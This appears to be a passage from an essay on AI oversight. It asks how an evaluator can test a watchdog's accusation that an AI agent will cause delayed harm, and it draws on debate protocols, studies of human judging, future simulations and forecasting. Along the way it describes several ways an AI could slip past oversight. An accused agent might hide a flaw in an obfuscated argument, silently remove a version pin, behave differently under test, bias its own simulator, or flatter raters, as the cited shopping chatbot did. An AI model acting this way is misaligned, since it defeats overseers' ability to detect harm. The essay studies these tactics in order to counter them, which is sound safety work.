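*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dispute over a large piece of code could narrow. A reviewing AI claims that one function returns a wrong value, the AI that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the two end up disagreeing about a library that the function uses. The judge then only has to look up which version of the library is running.

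The accusation about the shared package can narrow similarly. The watchdog claims that the agent could change what 60 services run by publishing a new version of its package. The agent answers that every service specifies version 2.3, so a new version has no effect until a person approves it. The watchdog accepts this for 59 services but claims that the billing service loads the newest version whenever it restarts. The agent points to the billing service's configuration file in the firm's code archive, which specifies version 2.3. The watchdog replies that the live server has a different file, which doesn't specify a version. The evaluator opens the file on the live server, which takes a minute and requires no understanding of the package.

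If the watchdog is right about the file, the agent can change what the billing service runs without anyone's approval. But the accusation has narrowed during the exchange from 60 services to one, and neither side has tested the claim that the agent *will* do harm. In a disputed computation, the last step settles the whole dispute because everything else follows from it, but here the watchdog could be right about the file and wrong about the agent. Before opening the file, the evaluator should get both sides to agree on what each possible result would show.

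The two sides can also argue about evidence of the agent's intentions. Suppose the watchdog adds that the agent itself deleted the version number, although no task called for it, and the change log confirms this. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 30% of the flagged agents that will go on to do harm would have made a deletion like this, compared with 3% of the harmless flagged agents. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the probability that the accusation is true from the earlier 7.4% to about 45%, so the accusation is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

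### Steps that nobody can look up yet

The two sides may agree on every present fact and still disagree about whether the agent will publish a harmful version before the end of 2028. They can break this into smaller questions, such as whether the agent will still have the right to publish next spring and whether anyone will review its releases, but the answers to these are also predictions.

The proofs about debate do not cover this situation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require an argument that people could check in full given enough time. A person with enough time could check every line of the package, but still could not find out today what the agent will do in 2028. Human raters could estimate the chance that the agent will publish a harmful version, and the protocol could compare a debater's estimate with theirs. But it would then reward the debater for predicting what people believe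 about 2028, which is foresight evaluation again.

Halving also depends on both sides running the same program from the same starting point. If the watchdog expects the firm to double in size and the agent expects it to replace the package within a year, their forecasts will differ from the first month, possibly without either containing a mistake. A search for the first difference might turn up something trivial, such as the week in which someone rebuilds a server. Even two runs of the same model will diverge if their random draws differ. Both sides would first have to accept one simulator and one set of random draws, and building a simulator that both would accept is itself a hard problem.

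### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can also fail when the answer is available today. In tests with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution to it at the time.

For example, let x be the product of two enormous prime numbers. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false but cannot tell which. Whichever range the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater divides it into ten smaller ones,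 and the process repeats. The debate will probably end at a small range that contains no factor, and the judge will then side with the dishonest debater.

An accused system could defend itself in the same way. It could split the claim that its package will do no harm in the next three years into 2,160 claims, one for each of 60 services in each of 36 months. The watchdog might have good general reasons to distrust the package but no reason to challenge one of these claims rather than another. A dishonest watchdog could also hide a weak accusation in a long chain of plausible steps.

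The 2023 protocols avoid the problem by requiring a complete argument that a person could check, but this gives up the advantage of exploring only the disputed part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* to keep that advantage. The debaters now have different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into parts.
2. The estimator gives probabilities that the parts are true. It does not have to find the flaw.
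3. The prover picks a part and claims that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a question that a person can answer. The prover gains only when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more when the error is larger.

Suppose an argument has 200 parts, exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each part a 1-in-200 chance of being false. Because the prover can't find the flaw either, whichever part it picks is probably true. The estimator is then off by only half a percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

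Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even one that obfuscates, without using vastly more computing power. They also proved that an honest prover can win if it knows the answer to every part of its argument and the argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, if each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. The three authors who later joined the paper found and corrected an error in an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

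A conclusion that rests on many studies can be quite stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find it works has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. An accusation of delayed harm is much less stable for its size. It needs all five of its links, so a mistake in any one can overturn it. Its ρ is therefore 5, the highest value a five-part argument can have.

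The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth to which the argument divides. With a depth of 3, the reward is 1/625 if ρ is 5 and 1/16 if ρ is 2. A small reward makes honest provers harder to tell from dishonest ones, and so harder to train. The watchdog would do better with a narrow claim that needs only two links, such as that the agent can publish new versions and that the billing service loads them automatically.

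The choice of prover also matters. The protocol rejects an honest prover whose argument is unstable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. That makes sense if the prover is proposing something that might be dangerous. But if the watchdog is the prover, the protocol could reject a true accusation. The firm could instead require the agent to prove that its package is safe, but then an honest agent may be unable to defend a harmless package.

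There is a larger gap between the proof and a working system. The proof constructs the estimator by a method that needs the true answers at every stage, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this method. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies protocols with a single prover. These might suit a firm that has no second system to argue the other side, although a single prover can't check what will happen in 2028 either.

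### How well people judge these arguments

Debate also depends on the evaluator recognising a good argument or a decisive fact. Three recent studies provide evidence about this, but none tested accusations of delayed harm.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses conversations from a seemingly encouraging 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people who consulted an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best. This pattern fits a strategy in which people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the AI, which would produce good scores without anyone detecting the AI's mistakes. The pattern did not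 appear for questions about long stories, where people had no prior knowledge to use.

They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered hard questions with help from an AI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a short argument for each possible answer were right 73% of the time. The arguments may have helped a little, but people still scored lower than the model alone.

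The main experiment gave people more time, about 20 minutes per question. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then did their own research online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to check. This group averaged 73% and the other group 74%, so neither did better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without research.

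The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Many participants said this was because they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Part of the trouble was the quality of the suggested checks. On the questions the model got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the checks likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

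An evaluator of delayed harm may be more likely to make this mistake, because nothing in 2026 can directly contradict a prediction about 2028. Each true detail in the watchdog's report could make the prediction feel more certain. The mistake would also lead to wrong answers more often, since trusting GPT-4 gave the right answer 75% of the time, while trusting the watchdog in the earlier example would give the right answer only 7.4% of the time.

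Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods with models that are now old, and they did not test debates in which each side answers the other. They note that earlier experiments found that debate worked better than a single AI adviser. The single advisers in those experiments argued for the right answer only half the time, so trusting them was a poor strategy. Trusting a watchdog that is usually wrong is also a poor strategy, so those experiments may be more relevant to accusations than the comparison with GPT-4.

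Evaluators can make the opposite mistake and overlook a harm they could have foreseen. Sheedy's *The Consequences People Don't See Coming (But Probably Should)* describes a 2025 study of "consequence neglect" by Rodriguez and Oppenheimer at Carnegie Mellon University. Participants rated proposed solutions to six everyday problems, such as excessive drinking at a college, then devised and rated their own solution to a seventh. They then listed two good and two bad consequences of each solution and rated all seven again. The exercise changed their ratings. For instance, they realised that if a college banned alcohol, students might drive elsewhere to drink.

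This suggests that people can often think of later harms when asked, and a watchdog's accusation could serve as that prompt. The study does not show that the second ratings were more accurate, because nobody tested the solutions. Anyone asked for two bad consequences will usually name two, even if the action is harmless, so an evaluator should also ask for innocent explanations and likely benefits.

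How the two sides argue can also affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate in which two AI systems accused different suspects in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have less effect.

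Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. A watchdog normally speaks first, so an advantage for the first speaker could help false accusations as well as true ones. But the evidence for this advantage is weaker than it looks, because there were only four stories and each kept the same speaking order throughout. The difference may come partly from the stories.

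The participants could not look anything up, so their task was harder than opening a configuration file. Among the 242 who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling every judge to look for physical evidence might help less than this difference suggests, because careful readers may be more likely to notice such evidence.

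## Simulating the future to test the accusation

When the watchdog and the accused agent agree on every present fact and disagree only about what will happen by 2028, the evaluator can build a model of the firm and run it forward to 2028. Each run is called a *rollout*. How much a rollout proves depends on what the model is made of. A copy of a server runs the same code as the original. An economic model replaces the real thing with equations, but the numbers in them come from measurements. A language model's prediction of how a firm's staff and customers will react to an outage is an educated guess.

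### Comparing two futures

The basic procedure is the same for all of these models:

1. Copy the present state, including the action that the watchdog objects to.
2. Make a second copy and undo the action there. For the backup job, this means deleting the job and changing nothing else.
3. Run both copies forward many times, drawing at random whatever nobody can know in advance, such as when the next disk will fail. Use the same draws for both copies, so that a disk that fails on 3 March in one also fails on 3 March in the other.
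4. Add up the harm in each set of rollouts and subtract.

If H is the harm in one rollout and ωᵢ is the i-th set of random draws, the estimate from N pairs of rollouts is:

added harm = (1/N) × Σ [H(with the action, ωᵢ) − H(without it, ωᵢ)]

Subtracting the rate of data loss without the backup job from the rate with it addresses the claim that the damage would not have happened otherwise, which inspection can only partly check. In an invented example, the firm loses data in 184 of 1,000 rollouts with the job and in 20 of 1,000 without it, so the job adds about 16 percentage points to the risk. Chance alone could move this estimate by about 2.6 points either way, or less if using the same random draws in both rollouts of a pair makes their outcomes more similar. With 100,000 pairs, the margin would shrink to about a quarter of a point.

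Running more rollouts does not correct a wrong assumption that all of them share. If the model is built on the assumption that staff test the backups every quarter, but nobody ever does, every rollout will contain that mistake. An error that adds the same amount of harm to both copies cancels out in the subtraction, but an error about the effect of the action itself remains in the result.

### Moving the clock forward on a real copy

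A simulation is most trustworthy when very little of it is made up. The evaluator copies the firm's server to a machine with no network access, sets the clock to shortly before the date in the script, lets the job run and then tries to restore a file.

Programmers used this method widely before the year 2000. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and nobody could be sure what they would do when 99 became 00. In the spring of 1999, American securities firms set test systems to dates around the turn of the year and ran practice trades with one another. As with the backup job, the possible harm had a known date, so the firms could look for it months in advance.

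An evaluator who runs the job successfully on a copy learns almost exactly what it does, but hardly anything new about whether it will do damage. In the earlier example, the evaluator was 99% sure what the script did and gave the job a 95% chance of running properly. A successful run would remove nearly all of both doubts. It would not change the 65% chance that the job survives for 14 months, or the 30% chance that the firm then needs a backup before anyone notices, so the chance of lost data would rise only from 18% to about 20%.

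If the evaluator jumps straight to the final date, none of the tasks scheduled for the months in between will run, including a clean-up that might have removed the job. Security certificates and software licences that staff would renew in real life will also expire in the copy, and that alone might stop the backups. The second copy, without the job, guards against wrongly blaming the job, because its backups would stop as well.

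Moving the clock only sets off triggers that depend on the clock, so it would have missed the XZ Utils backdoor. If the simulation doesn't include a trigger's conditions, the trigger never fires, however many rollouts the evaluator runs. A short test can miss even a date trigger. An evaluator who ran the NuGet database packages with the clock set to November 2028 and sent a single query would have an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

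A run that shows the damage is therefore much stronger evidence than a run that doesn't. Suppose the test exposes 70% of real dormant changes and never raises a false alarm. A positive result would prove that the change exists. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, so it would lower the probability that a flag is right from an already low 7.4% to about 2.3%.

For accusation (c), the evaluator can publish a deliberately broken version of the package inside the copy and count the services that fail. This measures how far the damage would spread, but not whether the agent would ever cause it. For accusation (b), the evaluator would have to run the agent itself in the copy and give it invented tasks to fill months of simulated time. The agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

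### What merger review learned from real prices

Competition authorities have long had to judge something like accusation (b) when they decide whether a proposed merger would give the merged firm more market power and lead it to raise prices. Leonard and Zona (2008) define simulation as using a structural economic model to predict the effects of a change in conditions or policy, and they describe merger review as its most common use. Economists can eventually check these predictions against actual prices, which is a great advantage.

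A simple merger simulation works as follows. Two airlines fly the same route. If one raises its fare, it loses passengers, and some of them switch to the other. After a merger, the same owner collects both fares, so a price rise costs it less. Let m be the share of the fare left after the cost of carrying the passenger, and let d be the share of lost passengers who switch to the other airline. For two identical airlines whose costs stay the same, and if nobody else reacts, the predicted fare rise is:

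- md / 2(1 − d), if each extra dollar always drives away the same number of passengers;
- md / (1 − m − d), if each extra 1% always drives away the same percentage of passengers.

If a $100 ticket costs the airline $70 to provide and a quarter of lost passengers switch to the partner, the first formula predicts a fare rise of 5% and the second about 17%. Both formulas fit today's fares and switching perfectly. They differ only in the response they predict from passengers to fares that nobody has charged yet.

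Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, compared simulated prices with the prices passengers paid after five American airline mergers in the 1980s. The standard method, which considers only how the change of ownership alters each firm's incentive to raise prices, did not generally forecast prices accurately. Peters then added post-merger data to the model to identify the sources of error. Much of the error arose because the airlines did not behave as the model assumed.

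An earlier working paper on six mergers was more favorable to the method. It found that the change of ownership accounted for a large part of the price rise, and that changes in costs or in the firms' conduct accounted for most of the rest. Both findings could be right, since a model can capture the main reason why prices rise and still predict poorly how much they will rise after a particular merger.

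Airlines publish fares and count passengers, so the model's inputs were about as good as economists ever get, but it was still wrong about what the firms would choose to do. This is worrying for an evaluator of accusation (b), who can list the agent's rights and credit to the last dollar but will still have to assume something about its conduct.

The reactions of others create a similar difficulty. If new airlines can easily start flying a route, a merger may have little lasting effect on fares, and a model that holds the number of competitors fixed will exaggerate the harm. *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (2022) simulates three mergers completed after the period its data cover, and one between United and US Airways. Using only earlier data is the right way to set up a test, because the outcome cannot influence the model. The paper also reports that refining how the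 simulation used its data materially changed the predictions.

Economists have done few checks of this kind. Linder (2023), in *Merger Simulation Evaluation in the U.S. Airline Industry*, still described the accuracy of conventional merger simulation as a largely unanswered question after some two decades of retrospective studies. Simulations of what AI agents will do with their access have no comparable record.

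### Showing raters a simulated outcome

Nobody has measured equations for how a customer will feel about a purchase or how staff will respond to an outage, so researchers have started to use language models for such questions. The clearest demonstration is Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS, by Liang and colleagues. It addresses the problem in their simulated shop, where a chatbot earned high ratings by raising customers' hopes and left them with the wrong television. The method changes when the rater gives the rating:

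1. A customer consults the chatbot and then buys one of three products or nothing.
2. A *world model*, here a second language model that predicts what happens next, produces the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer wanted. It does not see the conversation.
3. The rater sees the conversation and the outcome, and then says which of two shops gave the better service.
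4. The researchers train the chatbot on these judgments.

Even if the world model makes mistakes, the chatbot cannot steer them in its own favour. This holds only while the chatbot's claims stay out of the world model's input.

Liang and colleagues also proved a limit on the error that comes from showing the rater only part of the future. Suppose the customer receives a reward at each step, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. If the rater sees N steps of the future, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is wrong by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the limit is 8.1 for one step and about 0.05 for 50 steps. The result assumes that the outcomes the rater sees are correct. Hindsight is of little use if it stops too early. With one step per month, a rater who saw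 a year of the firm's future would miss the backup job entirely.

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants, and each conversation concerned three options, each with a price and eight features. For each setting, the researchers trained the chatbots on 10,000 comparisons by a simulated rater. Training on immediate ratings did the same damage in the other two settings as in shopping, while training on hindsight ratings improved true utility in all three.

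They then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios and assigned half to each kind of chatbot. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to keep the product. The table gives the results for this study and for one of the simulated shops. True utility again runs from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the best one.

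| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

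People rated the two chatbots equally well before they knew the outcome, even though one was leading most of its customers to purchases they would regret. An evaluator who judges an accusation by how convincing each side sounds may miss a delayed harm in the same way.

The world model did not have to be very good. When the researchers replaced it with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. Keeping the outcome independent of the chatbot's claims apparently mattered more than predicting it precisely.

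The main version of the method left a gap in the protection because the rater learned only about the product that the customer chose. In one example, a chatbot trained this way presented a $950 dishwasher as the only suitable one, although another suitable one cost $770. The rater would have seen a satisfied customer with a suitable dishwasher. A simulation that shows only the future with the accused action has the same gap, which is a good reason to run the second copy, without that action.

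The outcomes in RLHS were short and simple. The "future" consisted of looking up whether a product had a certain feature, a fact already settled at the time of purchase. No events unfolded over months, and nobody adapted to them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages will need simulations that respond to how events develop. Their work is good evidence that a simulated outcome can protect a rater from manipulation, but it does not show that a language model can correctly simulate what will happen in 2028.

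### Projecting advice through society

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to simulating a real delayed harm. Its system asks a language model what could happen in society if somebody followed a chatbot's advice. The model lists possible events, then the events that each of these could cause, and so on, producing a branching graph. It rates each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and records whether the event would come within days, months or years. The system picks out the most important events, identifies groups of people they would affect, such as small business owners, and has the model describe each group's concerns. The chatbot then uses this feedback to rewrite its advice.

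To test the idea, the researchers assembled 100 requests that look harmless but could lead to harm indirectly. A language model wrote the requests and drafted chains of consequences, and human annotators decided the final labels. The system improved accuracy in recognising indirect harm by more than 20% over methods without projection. On three existing safety benchmarks, GPT-4o compared the system's rewritten answers with those from three other methods. The rewritten answers won 92% to 95% of comparisons on the easiest benchmark and 52% to 61% on the hardest, which has harmful requests hidden in long stories.

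These figures show that thinking about consequences makes a chatbot's advice more careful, at least as judged by GPT-4o, but not that the projected events would happen. Of the errors the researchers found in the projections, 71.6% were causal, meaning that one event did not plausibly lead to the next. Causal errors are the most serious kind when testing an accusation of delayed harm, because the accusation is itself a claim that one thing will lead to another.

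Sun and colleagues made only one comparison with real events, using the Volkswagen scandal that became public in 2015. Volkswagen had sold cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. The researchers described such a plan to a chatbot without naming the firm or the year. The chatbot at first offered to help, but it advised strongly against the plan after the system projected investigations and public anger.

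This result is less impressive than it looks, because language models are trained on many accounts of the scandal and can draw on them even when the name is left out. A system that predicted investigations and public anger after every action would also have passed. A fairer test would mix plans that ended badly with similar plans that did not, and would use only events later than the model's training data.

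### How well simulated people match real ones

According to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), most work on simulating people with language models has not calibrated the results against observed behaviour. Several recent studies have compared the two, with mixed results.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict groups of people's answers to questions from 20 datasets, ranging from moral dilemmas to economic choices. A model scores 100 if it predicts the spread of answers exactly and 0 if it does only as well as assuming that every answer is equally popular. If 70% of people chose the first of two answers and a model predicted 82%, it would be off by 12 points, compared with 20 for an even split, and would score about 40. The best model averaged 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models did better, so the much stronger systems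 of 2026 may well do better still. But the test used single questions, so it didn't measure whether models can predict how people respond to a series of events or to each other.

An evaluator needs to know how an action changes what people do, which can be harder to predict than what they do in general. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data on 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment that tested 11 messages about climate change. Three small language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But in predicting how much a message changed the answers, the language models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by a little over 4.

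Making the simulation more lifelike could even make its estimates of an action's effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic individual answers, as a developer without experimental results would have to do. The errors in the estimated effects of the messages then grew in eight of nine cases. In the worst case, which concerned what people would actually do for the environment, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. One cause seems to be that the models tie people's actions too closely to their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 in the human data, but 0.39 in one model's simulated data. A simulation of a firm may therefore misestimate the effect of the accused action even if the simulated staff seem believable.

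A simulation can also match reality for a trivial reason. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalysed 70 experiments in which researchers had compared GPT-4's predictions with the effects on people. For 72% of GPT-4's matches, a prediction of no effect would have matched too. Still, GPT-4 matched 16 effects for which "no effect" was wrong, about ten times as many as a simulation that did not respond to the interventions would have matched. GPT-4 therefore had some real predictive ability, though much less than its total number of matches suggested. Simulations of harm can be checked the same way, by comparing them with a simulator that always predicts "no harm". If only 1 action in 200 is harmful, that simulator will be right 99.5% of the time.

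When simulated people interact, small choices by the programmer can decide the outcome. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The copies cooperated 98% of the time when given a plain description of their character, and 23% of the time when given a more descriptive text about the same character. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the same rewording shifted cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average, so the interaction magnified the effect. Interaction dampened the effect for another model, so a programmer can't tell in advance whether it will magnify or dampen the effect of a small choice.

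Averages can conceal such problems. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared simulated office days with 43 hours of recordings from a real office. Adding statistics about how people really moved between activities produced the most accurate overall mix of activities, but it also split the day into too many short pieces and made each worker's days too similar to one another. Agreement across the group sometimes hid errors about individuals. An accusation usually concerns one agent in one firm, so a simulation that is accurate on average may still be wrong about the case in question.

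The study closest to an evaluator's task is *GPS-Bench* by Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), which asks language models to predict the effects of AI policies and checks the answers against the historical record. One question is whether a policy will help or harm each group it affects. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a single model that considered all the groups at once scored 0.77. When separate simulated agents each spoke for one group, the score fell to 0.65. Three rounds of discussion between the agents produced a rich story of lobbying and alliances but raised the score only to 0.70.

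Le and colleagues also had a model predict whether each policy would be adopted. Given information about the events leading up to the policy, the model had a balanced accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a rule based only on the jurisdiction. An evaluator should ask for such a comparison before commissioning a simulation, because a simple base rate may do nearly as well.

### How errors add up over many steps

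A simulation of the next 14 months uses the output of each step as the input to the next. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 300-step simulation has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of containing no errors. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 74%. For half of these simulations to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.77% of the time.

This calculation slightly underestimates the reliability of simulations, since most errors do not matter. A rollout that gets the date of a staff meeting wrong may still be right about the backups. Some errors correct themselves, as when a simulated administrator forgets a task on Monday and does it on Tuesday. But the calculation can also overestimate reliability, because it assumes that errors are independent and one error can cause others. A rollout that wrongly has the firm dismiss its only backup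 specialist in March will be wrong about everything that depends on that person afterwards.

Simulating a shorter chain of events helps. The evaluator of the backup job could replace a simulation of 400 days of office life with a model based on three measured quantities: how often scheduled jobs disappear, how often the firm needs a backup, and how long a failed backup goes unnoticed. I expect this model to be more accurate than one that simulates the employees, even though it would look cruder.

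The evaluator can also test a simulator on the past. The firm probably has records of its systems from 14 months ago, so the simulator can start from there and predict the present. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for long-running social simulations, takes a similar precaution by checking whether its simulated people reproduce well-understood group behaviour before researchers use it for policy questions. One successful test would cover only a single 14-month period, probably one without sabotage. A failed test would be more informative, because it would be a good reason to ignore the simulator's forecast for the next 14 months.

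### Who builds the simulator

The accused system should not supply the simulator, even if its intentions are good. As *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out, a system that chooses actions by simulating them will tend to favour actions whose outcomes it predicts too optimistically. Suppose the system considers 100 plans that each have a 10% chance of causing harm, and its simulator's estimates are typically off by 3 percentage points. The plan that looks safest will have an estimated risk of only about 2.5%, although its true risk is still 10%. If the evaluator checks that plan with the same simulator, the evaluator will get the same low estimate.

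The watchdog should not supply the character description either. If rewording a description can move cooperation from 98% to 23%, whoever writes it can probably get the simulated future they want. The watchdog could try 50 versions and submit the most alarming one without making a false statement in its report.

A third party could build the model and fix its assumptions before learning what the watchdog has alleged. This is feasible for a firm's servers, because a copy should be the same whoever makes it. It is harder for a model of people, because the builder has to know roughly what the dispute is about to decide what to include. The evaluator may also have to insist that somebody run the simulation. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that many AI agents tend not to consult a simulator even when it would improve their foresight, and that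 this tendency is stronger in more capable models.

Another option is to let each side change the assumptions and to run every version. Suppose accusation (c) leads to serious damage in 40% of rollouts under the watchdog's assumptions and 2% under the agent's. The evaluator can swap the assumptions one at a time to see which one causes the difference. If it is the number of services that load new versions automatically, the evaluator can have them counted. More likely, it will be the chance that the agent publishes a harmful version, which each side supplied as an input. The rollouts only multiply that number by others, so the evaluator needs some other way to estimate it.

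## Forecasting whether the harm will come

After simulation, the evaluator still needs a probability that the agent will one day publish a harmful version of its package. The evaluator can ask for one from forecasters, human or AI, who have a record of accurate predictions. Their scores on earlier questions show how far to trust them only if those questions were of a similar kind and covered a similar length of time.

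### Writing the accusation as a question

The claim "The agent will later harm the firm through its package" is too vague to forecast, because people could disagree afterwards about whether it had come true. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a grant-maker's review of predictions made at least ten years ahead, describes many old forecasts with this fault. One from 1964 expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks grew steadily over that period, so the verdict depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or millions. Poor records can also make a precise forecast impossible to settle. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but the researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

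Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), mention a test for the wording: a clairvoyant who knew the whole future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. A version of accusation (c) that comes close to passing might have these parts:

- **Event:** between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, a new release of a package stops the billing service for at least an hour.
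- **Resolution rule:** a named outside engineer decides, using the service's uptime log and the record of package releases. An outage due to an honest bug counts, because nobody may ever be able to establish what the agent intended.
- **Two probabilities:** one if the firm keeps the agent's package, and one if it switches to an established package now.

If the two probabilities are 12% and 3%, the agent's package adds nine percentage points of risk. Without the second figure, the watchdog would get credit for outages that any package might have caused.

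The probability of an outage "if the firm keeps the package" may be low even if keeping it would be dangerous, because firms mostly keep packages that their engineers have checked and found harmless. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives a political example. Voters may elect a party because the economy is already bad, and the economy then stays bad even though the party didn't cause it. The evaluator can reduce this problem by specifying a reason for keeping the package that has nothing to do with its safety, such as a freeze on all software changes.

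According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect AI to improve gradually but think it is still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions. They are now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

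### Combining links and months

The probability that the accusation is true is the product of the probabilities of its five links, as in the backup example, provided each is conditional on the earlier links holding. If each link has an 80% chance, the accusation has a 33% chance of being true (0.8^5), so it is probably false even though each link is likely. At 90% per link the result is 59%, and at 70% it is 17%.

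The fifth link, that the damage would not have happened otherwise, does the same job as the second of the two probabilities. The first four links give a 41% chance of damage if the firm keeps the package. If a fifth of that damage would have happened anyway, the chance without the package is about 8%, and 41 minus 8 is again 33. (This assumes that the package never prevents an outage.)

For a danger that continues over time, the forecaster can start from the risk in a single period. If f is the risk in each period and T is the number of periods:

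chance of at least one harmful event = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A steady risk of 2% a month comes to 38% over 24 months. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts that give the wrong answer. Adding up the monthly risks gives 48%, and would give 100% after 50 months. Averaging them gives 2%, as if the length of the period made no difference. They also note that people tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates.

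The formula works only if each month carries the same risk regardless of what happened before. The backup job breaks this condition because it carries no risk until its trigger date. The package can break it too, though less obviously. Suppose that 10% of agents like this one are saboteurs, each with a 20% chance of acting in any month, and that the other 90% will never act. The average risk in the first month is 2%, as before. Over 24 months, nearly all the saboteurs act, so the risk is just under 10% rather than the 38% the formula gives. A forecaster who doesn't know what kind of agent it is should therefore estimate separately how likely it is to be a saboteur and how soon a saboteur would act.

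### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the *Brier score*, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always says 50% always scores 0.25. The score is *proper*, which means forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

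A forecaster can get a low Brier score on rare events without any skill. If 1 action in 200 is harmful, always predicting "no harm" gives an almost perfect score of 0.005. A useful test is therefore whether a forecaster scores better than one who knows only the base rate.

Many harms also vary in size, so the evaluator may want a forecast that covers every possible amount of damage. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, can judge such a forecast:

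CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the actual outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible cut-off z.

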